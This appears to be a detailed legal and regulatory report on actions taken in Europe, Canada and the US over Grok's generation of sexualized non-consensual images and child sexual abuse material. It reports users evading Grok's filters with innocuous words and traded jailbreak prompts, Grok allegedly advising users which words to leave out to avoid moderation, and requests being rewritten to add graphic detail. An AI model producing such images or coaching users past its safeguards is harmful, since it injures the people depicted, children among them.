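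Two other Commission decisions about X are easy to confuse with the Grok case. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, the first fine under the Act, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). That plan probably concerns the transparency breaches, since the Commission has made no decision on Grok that X would need to comply with.

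The EU has banned AI "nudification" tools, but the ban took effect in the first week of December, too late to cover what Grok did in January.

### Ireland's inquiry

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining sexualized images of people in Europe, including children, that Grok apparently made and published on X. It announced the inquiry on 17 February, a day after notifying XIUC, the company that Ofcom is also investigating. Because XIUC is based in Dublin, the commission is the lead regulator for X's data protection duties across the EU.

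As in the ICO's British case, the law applies because a recognisable photograph is personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation does with such data. If a stranger asks @Grok to put a woman from Cork in a bikini, Grok's software takes in her photograph, alters it and posts the result, and each step is processing. The new picture is false, but it still appears to show her, so it is very likely her personal data too.

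The inquiry covers four articles of the GDPR:

- Article 5 sets general principles, such as fairness and accuracy.
- Article 6 requires a lawful basis for using the data. The woman in Cork has not consented, so XIUC would probably have to show that it had a legitimate interest that outweighed hers.
- Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product from the start.
- Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk.

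XIUC could blame the user who requested the image, as it may in the ICO's case. The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, but according to its preamble, the exemption does not cover companies that provide the means to do it.

The inquiry is limited to Grok "within the X platform", which seems to exclude the separate app and website. But the boundary is unclear. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that the "edit image" button sent users from X to Grok's own website, where they could make the picture and then post it back on X.

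The Irish regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its global annual revenue, as Hargreaves Lansdown noted when the inquiry opened. It does not appear to have announced any findings from that inquiry. It also has an older inquiry into XIUC, opened in April 2025, over the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). Because the older inquiry concerns training data, it would matter even if Grok had never generated images undressing people.

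Irish police are handling individual cases separately from the regulator, which is examining the company's conduct. They had about 200 investigations into Grok images by mid-January and 244 by 3 March, about half of them related to CSAM. These could lead to the prosecution of people who requested or shared the images.

### What Canada found

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has already answered several of the questions that Ireland is asking, but under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. He opened his case against X Corp. and X.AI LLC on 15 January and published his conclusions on 11 June. His *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) is the most detailed official account so far of what the companies did before and during the scandal.

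Dufresne found two breaches. The companies had used people's personal information to make sexualized deepfakes without valid consent, and a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. He held that a deepfake is personal information even though what it shows never happened, because it appears to be about a specific person. The companies needed express consent for images this sensitive, and they admitted they had no process for obtaining it.

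X Corp. and xAI answered that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They argued that it is the user who collects and uses the photograph, for personal or artistic purposes that the law exempts. Dufresne rejected this because the companies built the tool, host it and make money from it. He accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a service like X, but held that the companies had created that difficulty themselves. His reasoning is persuasive, because a company that cannot check consent can still refuse to generate an image that undresses the person in a photograph.

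#### The assessments made before launch

X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model, Aurora, which xAI introduced in December 2024. It did not update that assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about two months after the surge.

xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that the account involved no new processing and was merely "an alternative means of access" to existing services. That may be true of the software, but it ignores the harm done by posting the pictures in public. xAI did foresee that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might do it at once.

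These documents suggest the same gap as X's annual reports to the Commission, and anyone investigating compliance with Article 35 would want to ask about them. They don't settle the European cases, though, because XIUC may have made its own assessments.

#### The companies' account of the surge

The companies told Dufresne that they added the "edit image" button on 23 and 24 December and learned of the abuse on 28 December. X Corp. started its crisis protocol that day, and both companies began searching for offending material. But they did not introduce the main technical restrictions until 8 January, more than ten days after learning of the abuse, and Dufresne considered that too long.

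They also gave the best evidence yet for their claim that users were evading safeguards. They said some people used innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss" to get explicit images out of @Grok. That probably happened, but plain requests for bikini pictures worked too.

Their evidence of improvement was much weaker. X Corp. said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't give the total, so the remaining number could still be large. It had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users, a figure that excludes unreported posts. xAI could not give a comparable figure for the separate app and website because it had no reliable way of counting.

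Even after the March paywall, free users may have been able to make some images in the ordinary chat tab. xAI told Dufresne that it had barred non-subscribers from making images in the Imagine tab, but had only limited how much they could generate in the chat tab.

#### The remedies

Dufresne's strongest recommendation was that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show him that the safeguards worked. They refused, disagreeing with his conclusions and arguing that their new measures made a suspension unwarranted. They did agree to the rest:

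- a formal process for spotting privacy problems in new products, within six months
- a yearly audit of Grok's safeguards by an independent outside body
- evidence within six months that they look for sexualized deepfakes proactively
- a progress report within three months on user warnings, audits and testing before release
- quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards work

The audit could be the most valuable of these, because outsiders have so far had to judge Grok by trying to misuse it. But Dufresne cannot impose fines or compel changes (The American Bazaar, 2026). If the companies break their promises, he would have to ask the Federal Court for an order, as his office once did against Facebook.

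He acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of protection, but left the complaint unresolved because he found that they had not shown the protections to be effective. The six-month deadlines fall around 11 December. Neither side appears to have published the progress report due in September.

### The Dutch ban

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press. It sent xAI and X a formal demand on 4 February, and the court ruled 50 days later. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) used preliminary relief proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent disputes, to hear the case against X Corp., XIUC and the company that runs Grok.

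At the hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that nobody could guarantee to prevent all abuse and that the company should not be punished for what malicious users do. They also pointed to the restrictions introduced in January. Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* reports that Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing. This led the judge to doubt that the restrictions worked. The court added penalties to "ensure that the defendants actually do what they claim to be striving for", as quoted by The Record.

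On 26 March the court banned Grok from making or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also banned making or distributing CSAM there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make such images, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The companies also had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied.

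Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land (2026). A company that disobeyed from the start would have reached that limit in early July, and the daily penalty would then give it no further reason to comply.

Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The court ordered the companies to stop generating undressed images only of people who live in the Netherlands. Still, Offlimits has a practical point, because xAI cannot comply by blocking Dutch users alone. A user in Texas can upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht.

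WIRED found sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June, but these don't by themselves prove a breach, because the women it identified may not have been Dutch residents. Nobody appears to have reported that Offlimits has collected a penalty or that the companies have appealed.

The judges also found violations of EU privacy rules, according to *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* (Brandstätter, 2026). Their finding does not bind the Irish regulator, but it makes it harder for XIUC to argue that privacy law is irrelevant to what Grok's users ask for.

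### The French criminal case

France's case is the only one of these that could end in a criminal conviction of Musk. It began in January 2025, long before the image scandal, when Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, complained that changes to X's algorithm were distorting public debate (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). Prosecutors added Holocaust denial to the investigation in November 2025, after Grok generated text questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, and sexual deepfakes in January 2026.

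Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, with Europol present. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) also invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the people who had managed X, formally or in practice. X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and Musk called the search a "political attack". *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reported that Musk did not attend his interview. Because the interview was voluntary, his absence was not an offence, and prosecutors said it would not stop their investigation.

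On 6 May, prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine sets of suspected offences, including complicity in possessing CSAM, distributing sexual deepfakes, and using Grok to deny crimes against humanity. Others concern personal data and X's algorithm.

Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X.AI Holdings Corp., X Corp. and "X AI" under formal investigation. A person or company under formal investigation is a suspect and can see the case file, but has not been found guilty. The judges can later send the case to trial or drop it. If a suspect ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places the suspect under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

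#### Why a criminal case is different

Sharing sexual deepfakes is a crime in France, punishable by up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The fine would be trivial for Musk, but a conviction would be serious. A company can treat a regulator's fine as a business cost, whereas a criminal court can convict a manager personally and send him to prison.

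Criminal guilt is also harder to prove. The European Commission only has to show that X failed in its duties, whereas complicity in French law means knowingly helping someone else commit an offence. Prosecutors would need evidence of what Musk knew and did. According to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X*, experts they consulted believed that safeguards could have prevented the abuse. But carelessness alone would not prove complicity, so the internal documents that investigators sought in the February search may matter more than the experts' opinions.

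Unlike Musk, Yaccarino left X in July 2025, five months before the surge, so it is hard to see how she could be responsible for those images. But some of the other suspected offences date from her time in charge, as do the first reports of Grok undressing women.

#### The suspicion about the share price

Prosecutors have also suggested to the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone may have deliberately orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before the SpaceX listing (Fortune, 2026). They have published no evidence of this. Musk and X's head of product celebrated the increase in use, but that does not show that they arranged the controversy, and the list of suspected offences from May does not include market manipulation.

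The Justice Department told French authorities it would not help them investigate X, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cites. Without American help, French judges will struggle to question Musk or enforce a warrant while he stays in the United States. A warrant could still make travel to France risky for him.

#### The case since the summer

In August there was talk that French magistrates might stop treating X as a host of other people's posts and pursue it as a co-author of offences, which could make it possible to block X in France. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) presented this as unconfirmed, and nothing public seems to have come of it.

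Later that month, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. She does so in a book due out on 2 September, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). The judges had evidently not placed him under investigation that month, almost four months after prosecutors asked them to, and they do not appear to have announced it since.

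## What do US states and federal agencies allege?

Oregon and Virginia allege that SpaceX and the companies that run Grok and X misled consumers about their safeguards against sexual images made without consent. The two states filed separate lawsuits on 23 November 2026, and New Mexico sued on 1 December. Baltimore had brought a similar case in March. Oregon and Virginia rely on ordinary consumer-protection law, so they can win without proving that any particular image was a crime. No court appears to have decided any of these claims, and federal agencies have done much less in public than the states.

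### The two complaints

Oregon and Virginia were the first states to sue over Grok, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, filed in a state court in Richmond, and Oregon's, Dan Rayfield, filed in Multnomah County. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, reports that both states named the parent company, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., as a defendant. Naming SpaceX does not settle whether it is liable for what Grok did before SpaceX bought xAI.

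Oregon alleges that safeguards were missing at every stage from testing before release to monitoring afterwards. Virginia argues that most major AI developers avoided the problem by designing their products so that nobody could make sexualized images with them, but that Musk's companies "declined to implement these safeguards".

Allowing sexual content made the companies' task harder. A developer that bans all of it only has to detect nudity or sexual poses. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok, with its adult setting on, was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". To apply that rule, software has to judge whether each person pictured is real and whether they are an adult, and it does both poorly. Offering adult content isn't unlawful in itself, but the companies' choice to offer it weakens any claim that the abuse was unforeseeable.

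Virginia also quotes the instructions that xAI published for Grok. Rankin reports that xAI told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. The statement about those words is literally true, since a 19-year-old is a teenager, and xAI could add that the instructions were only one of several layers of protection. But giving users the benefit of the doubt about age is a bad rule for a tool that can produce nudity, and xAI can hardly dispute wording it published.

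Investigators from Jones's office tested Grok shortly before the state sued. They found its moderation inconsistent, and the complaint says Grok would tell users which words to leave out to avoid triggering it. This seems to be the closest anyone outside the company has come to testing the filters that SpaceXSI now describes. Virginia's case will be stronger if the state can show that the advice worked.

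### How a consumer-protection claim works

A prosecutor bringing a criminal case over one of the January pictures would have to show that it met a legal definition, which is doubtful for many bikini edits. The prosecutor would normally pursue the user who requested the picture. A consumer-protection claim instead starts with the company's public statements.

Each state picks out particular statements and then has to show that they were false or misleading, by comparing them with how Grok behaved. Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and xAI's own rules against it, according to Silverman. Virginia also attacks what X said in January about its new restrictions. The images are evidence of how well the safeguards worked, so a state doesn't have to prove a separate offence for each one. The estimate of 3 million sexualized images is therefore more useful here than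 in a criminal trial, although the companies can still object to its broad definition.

X's announcement of 14 January is probably the best target for a deception claim, because it promised a specific block on bikini edits that outside testers got past within two weeks. In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images even when users warned it that the people shown had not consented, according to Claims Journal. Virginia also complains that the app and website kept producing the images. That point is weaker because the block covered only Grok's account on X, though a literally true statement can still mislead consumers.

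The "zero tolerance" claim will be harder to prove false, because the companies can say that it describes how they treat offenders and that they never promised Grok could not make an illegal picture.

In its second claim, Oregon alleges that the companies failed to disclose known, significant defects when people received the product. To prove this, the state needs evidence of what the companies knew and when. The Canadian privacy commissioner has already published some, including xAI's "low" rating of the risk of sexualized deepfakes.

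Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an "unconscionable" trade practice, regardless of what the companies said about it. This is its most ambitious claim. A company can fix a misleading statement by rewriting it or adding a warning, without changing the product. If the court accepts Oregon's argument, a warning would not be enough, but the court would first have to agree that a trade practices law covers this kind of engineering decision.

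Suing over the companies' own promises may also help the states avoid Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

Both states face the difficulty that xAI advertised Grok as permissive. Virginia itself points out that the company marketed Grok from the outset as willing to "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The companies could argue that nobody who read this expected a cautious product. But someone can know that a chatbot tells dirty jokes and still believe it won't generate images of her undressed. Julie Yukari, the musician in Rio de Janeiro, assumed it wouldn't, and a user in Richmond or Portland could easily have done the same.

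### What the states are asking for

Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each willful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. Oregon will specify at trial how much it wants. Popular AI points out that the totals depend on what counts as one violation. Oregon asks the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. If the court found a hundred violations, the maximum would be $2.5 million, which is trivial for SpaceX. If a Virginia court counted one violation for each of a million X accounts, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Jones says millions of Virginians have X accounts, but a court might not count violations by account, and it could set a penalty far below the maximum.

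Both states also want the companies to give up what they earned from any violations. Virginia alleges in its complaint that limiting image-making to subscribers in January did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". The paywall may also matter because subscription payments are easier to trace than advertising revenue. Virginia would still have to work out how much of that money came from the conduct it objects to, since most subscribers presumably paid for other things.

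Virginia is also asking for restitution to consumers. But the civil penalties would go to the state, and a woman whose photograph Grok altered may not count as a consumer who lost money. She would probably have to file her own lawsuit to be compensated.

Finally, both states want court orders against further violations, which could matter more to the public than the money. Canada's commissioner could only recommend that the companies suspend Grok Imagine, and they refused, but a company that ignores a court order risks further penalties. If an order only repeats the statute, the companies would still decide what to fix. Requiring independent testing, for example, would let outsiders see whether the filters work.

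### The hotline figures

US companies must report apparent CSAM they find on their services to the CyberTipline, the hotline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, noted in a letter to the center that no law requires these reports to include specific information.

According to hotline figures in Oregon's complaint, xAI and X Corp. together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. The complaint also includes hotline figures for xAI alone, which sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025. Fewer than a tenth of those were initially actionable.

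The jump in January is weak evidence of how much illegal material Grok made, because the joint total also counts X Corp.'s reports, which include ordinary uploads that have nothing to do with AI. xAI told Grassley that it had sent more than 127,000 reports so far in 2026. Even if it sent all of those in January, roughly 93,000 of that month's reports must have come from X Corp. Some of those may have concerned pictures that Grok made, but the total doesn't show how many.

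The companies also searched harder after they learned of the abuse on 28 December, and a company that searches harder will report more even if the amount of material stays the same. Meta made this argument to Grassley about its own reports, which it said were "not an indication that the problem is worse on Meta apps". The argument suits Meta, which reports the most, though Meta says the center has repeatedly made the same point.

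Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because Grok's output of images on X had just risen about fourteenfold. Some of the additional reports probably concerned those images, but nobody has published a breakdown that separates the two causes.

The figures are better evidence of what the companies knew. xAI sent an average of about 370 reports a day in 2025, so it can hardly say it didn't know that people might use its services to exploit children. This could support Oregon's claim about undisclosed defects and help both states show that violations were willful. The companies will presumably answer that the law requires them to report suspected abuse, and that a company shouldn't be worse off for doing so.

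The small number of actionable reports shows that xAI was bad at reporting in 2025, though it wasn't the worst. Amazon's AI business sent more than 1.1 million reports that year, and none was actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Still, xAI's record undercuts SpaceXSI's assurance in November that it notifies law enforcement.

xAI has since agreed to include names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, the Senate Judiciary Committee announced. In August 2026 the center told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned, xAI among them, had significantly improved their reports. So the figure of 10% describes xAI in 2025, and the company could fairly object if the states presented it as current.

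### SpaceXSI's reply

On the day of the lawsuits, SpaceXSI issued a statement blaming users for breaking its terms of service and evading its safeguards. Claims Journal notes that the statement did not directly address the complaints. SpaceX is also suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM.

Pointing to the terms of service leaves much of these claims unanswered, because the terms show what users agreed to, while the states are suing over what the companies told users. Users and companies can both be at fault. Users' behaviour is still relevant because a company is less likely to have broken the law willfully if determined abusers outwitted it than if it left a known vulnerability unfixed. Virginia alleges that people openly traded "jailbreak" prompts for Grok and that the companies did not promptly deal with them.

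In the statement, SpaceXSI tells the public that classifiers check every request and every finished image. This is the same type of factual claim about safety that the states are suing over. It will help the company resist a strict court order if it is true, but will strengthen the case against the company if investigators can show it is false.

### What the other actions have produced

| Authority | Date | Action | Public result by early December 2026 |
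|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | September 2025 | Questions to xAI and six other companies about companion chatbots | No findings on xAI |
| California | 14 and 16 January 2026 | Investigation, then a demand to stop | No lawsuit or finding |
| 35 attorneys general | Late January 2026 | Joint letter to xAI | Three of the signatories have since sued |
| Baltimore | 24 March 2026 | Lawsuit under a city ordinance | No ruling reported |
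| Senator Grassley | From spring 2026 | Questions to eight companies about hotline reports | Better reports, according to the center |
| New Mexico | 1 December 2026 | Lawsuit that also names Musk himself | Too recent for a ruling |

California was the first state to act, but it has said little publicly since. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called Grok's role in the images "shocking" when he announced his investigation on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). X then announced its block on bikini edits, but this evidently did not satisfy Bonta. On 16 January he sent a letter demanding that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

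xAI had five days to respond, ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse* reported. A letter of this kind has no force by itself, since only a court can order a company to stop. It does put the company on notice, which would make later violations harder to excuse. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, wrote on 23 November that there had been no update on the investigation since January. Bonta may still be gathering evidence, as state investigations often take longer than this.

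In their letter, 35 attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual sexual images, remove existing ones, act against the users who had made them, and let X users stop Grok from editing their posts. Oregon, Virginia and New Mexico signed. When it announced the letter, the North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that xAI's measures "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images". SpaceXSI could quote this in its defence to support the claim that the company acted and that its action had some effect.

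Jones and Rayfield are both Democrats, but Utah's Republican attorney general, Derek Brown, also signed the letter. Claims Journal reports that several states had announced investigations before the November lawsuits. *Musk's SpaceX Slapped With Lawsuits Over Explosion of Sick Images* (Thompson, 2026) reports that more states are investigating. Apart from the three that have sued, none appears to have announced a result.

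Baltimore tried the consumer-protection approach eight months before Oregon and Virginia. Its central claim is that the companies broke the city's consumer-protection law by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). The city is asking for civil penalties and a court order, but a city ordinance gives it a narrower legal basis than a state has. A win could still give other governments a model.

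### The federal response

Before he sued, Jones told Reuters, "In the absence of federal action, AGs have stepped into the breach." Advocacy groups had asked federal agencies to act. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), dated 5 January, repeated a request that 15 groups had first made on 15 August 2025, less than two weeks after xAI launched Grok Imagine. NCOSE, a campaign group against sexual exploitation, urged the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate X. Neither agency appears to have announced an investigation into the images.

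The FTC already had an inquiry on another subject that covered xAI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they limit harm to children from chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. It did so under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting any company of breaking the law. Some of its questions concerned testing before and after release, so xAI's answers might help clarify Oregon's allegations about testing. The FTC can use what it learns to open a case later.

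#### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, is the main federal law on non-consensual intimate images. It criminalizes knowingly publishing such an image of an identifiable person, including a realistic AI-made one, and the Justice Department prosecutes offenders. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove these images on request, and the FTC enforces that requirement.

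Under the Take It Down Act, a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself on X can send X a signed request that identifies the picture and states that she did not agree to its publication. X then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If X does nothing, she can complain to the FTC, which can seek civil penalties, but the Act doesn't let her sue X.

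Even if the removal duty had been in force, it would have done little about most of the January pictures. The Act covers images that show sexual conduct or certain uncovered body parts, including the genitals and a woman's nipples. An ordinary bikini edit falls outside that definition, even if it humiliates the person shown. A "transparent bikini" is a closer case, because a court would have to decide whether the body under it counts as uncovered. British law expressly covers transparent clothing.

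The duty also begins only after someone has published the picture, and it applies mainly to services where people share their own content. X clearly qualifies, but the separate Grok app and website may not. Ofcom faces a similar gap in Britain. The FTC could still pursue xAI under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, which resembles the state laws Oregon and Virginia are using. The FTC does not appear to have done so, or to have brought a case against X under the Take It Down Act.

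## Can the people shown in the images win damages?

Some of them may, but no court appears to have awarded anyone damages over Grok's images or decided whether a claim can go to trial. American judges have ruled mostly on which court should hear the cases and whether claimants can stay anonymous. They have not yet decided the central dispute, whether Section 230 protects a company whose own AI made the picture. Recent rulings about AI-written advertisements favour the claimants. In London, the Labour MP Jess Asato is relying on privacy and data protection law, and SpaceXSI denies liability.

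### The main cases

| Case | Court | Defendants | Allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Clair | Federal court in New York, which ordered a transfer to Texas | X.AI Holdings Corp. | Grok made sexual images of her, some from childhood photographs | No ruling on the merits reported |
| Jane Doe and others | Federal court in San José, California | X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC | Grok made sexual images of four people without their consent | Staying in California, with class status undecided |
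| Jane Doe 1 and others | Federal court in San José, California | X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and Stability AI | The companies' AI models turned photographs of real children into CSAM | No ruling on dismissal or class status reported |
| Asato | High Court, London | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Misuse of private information and breach of data protection law | Defence filed, with no trial date reported |

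Ashley St. Clair, the commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on 15 January. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she alleges xAI failed to take the images down after she asked publicly and privately. Her lawyers' announcement, C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026), says the case moved from state to federal court almost immediately. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reports that a judge soon refused her an emergency order but told xAI to explain why she should not get an injunction. No injunction seems to have followed.

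The two California cases are proposed class actions, in which a few people ask to sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. A South Carolina woman filed *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026) on 23 January. She had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, as Hendrix explained in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (2026).

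Three others have joined her, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. An Ohio claimant says Grok posted at least six altered images over two days. A New Jersey man found two altered versions of a shirtless photo he had posted. The fourth, another South Carolina woman, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child. Those images never appeared on X. The original complaint seeks court orders and several kinds of damages, including punitive damages (Top Class Actions (2026)).

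Three Tennessee teenagers filed the other class action in March, which concerns only people shown as children. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), alleges that xAI also profited by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. The lawyers later added two claimants and a defendant, Stability AI, whose freely available image models they blame for other "nudify" apps.

One of the new claimants, Jane Doe 4, says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images from a photograph of her at age 11, then traded them online. Lieff Cabraser alleges that xAI's report to the US hotline included only the original, innocent photograph and no IP address, and that the company then ignored investigators for weeks. xAI has since agreed to include IP addresses in its reports.

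The companies generally blame users. When xAI sued a user over CSAM in July, it was facing lawsuits over such material itself, as Techdirt pointed out in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Suing an abuser is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether xAI shares the blame.

### The dispute over Texas

Since November 2024, X's terms of service have directed users to sue in northern Texas, and xAI's terms for Grok contain a similar clause. xAI has used these clauses to try to move the American cases there. The clauses send disputes to public courts, so arbitration has not been the issue, and there appears to be no ruling on it in the image cases.

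St. Clair lost this argument on 23 June. According to PPC Land, she had conceded seeing the terms. She asked the federal appeals court in New York to intervene, but the trial judge refused to pause the transfer because she had not shown she was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). The appeals court's answer doesn't appear to be public.

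xAI has also sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she broke the terms of service by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In August xAI was still asking the Texas court to keep its suit alive, Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported. The prospect of a countersuit could discourage people with less money from suing at all.

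Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X was "doing a form of judge shopping". X is headquartered in Texas, but outside the district it chose. The company didn't answer KQED's question about why it chose those courts.

The California claimants have done better. xAI said that the three who used X had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown what the sign-up screens looked like or which ones each claimant saw. They also said that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions. In late September Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to move the case or to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He had already let the claimants stay anonymous because he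 found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Kim reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

In August another San José judge had refused to enforce Grok's Texas clause in a case about users' private queries. She found that the notice, in grey and white type at the bottom of a black screen, was too easy to miss. So the result depends a good deal on what each person saw and admits to having seen. Someone who has never used X or Grok, such as a child whose relative uploads a photograph, has not agreed to any terms.

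Where the case is heard could also affect the result, because most of the useful rulings on AI and Section 230 come from California, and a judge in Texas doesn't have to follow them.

### Who made the picture?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user uploads a fake nude picture made elsewhere, X can normally rely on that protection. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create. Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), quotes the definition of a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. In California's federal courts, a service loses protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful.

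xAI could argue that Grok only carries out instructions. The user chooses the photograph, types the request and decides to humiliate someone, much as they might with ordinary photo-editing software. Jess Miers, then a lawyer for a technology trade group, made the general case that an AI's output depends "entirely" on its users' instructions. But she conceded that it would be hard to prove in court, GZERO Media reported.

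St. Clair argues in her complaint that what Grok generates and publishes is xAI's own creation. Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally values Section 230, also considers a chatbot the provider of its own content.

The closest court decision, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors said scammers had used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate Facebook ads for worthless shares. Meta argued that the scammers had supplied the message. On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, holding that the wording was "still the creation of Meta" even though the scammers had inspired it. The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case brought by people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake endorsements. They complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the ads. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI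 Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), says one way to read *Bouck* is that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that an AI model produces.

Judge Pitts himself let a near-identical claim against Meta survive dismissal in 2024, in *Forrest v. Meta*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. He is free to decide differently about Grok, but his earlier ruling is a very unfavorable precedent for xAI.

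The facts about Grok look stronger for claimants than those in *Bouck* in one respect. If a man uploads a lawful photograph of a clothed woman and asks for her in a transparent bikini, the sexual picture doesn't exist until Grok makes it. In *Bouck*, the scammers had already supplied the false promise of profit. But Meta's tool added material the advertisers had not specifically asked for, while Grok may only have given the man what he requested. Asato says SpaceXSI admits that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details. If claimants can prove that in the American cases, the comparison with ordinary editing software will be much less convincing.

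These rulings have limits. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that in *Forrest* and *Bouck* the court treated Meta's contribution as a question of fact and set no fixed rule. It also notes that X kept its protection in another California case, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, where it had used AI to moderate posts. Moderating posts, however, is quite different from making pictures.

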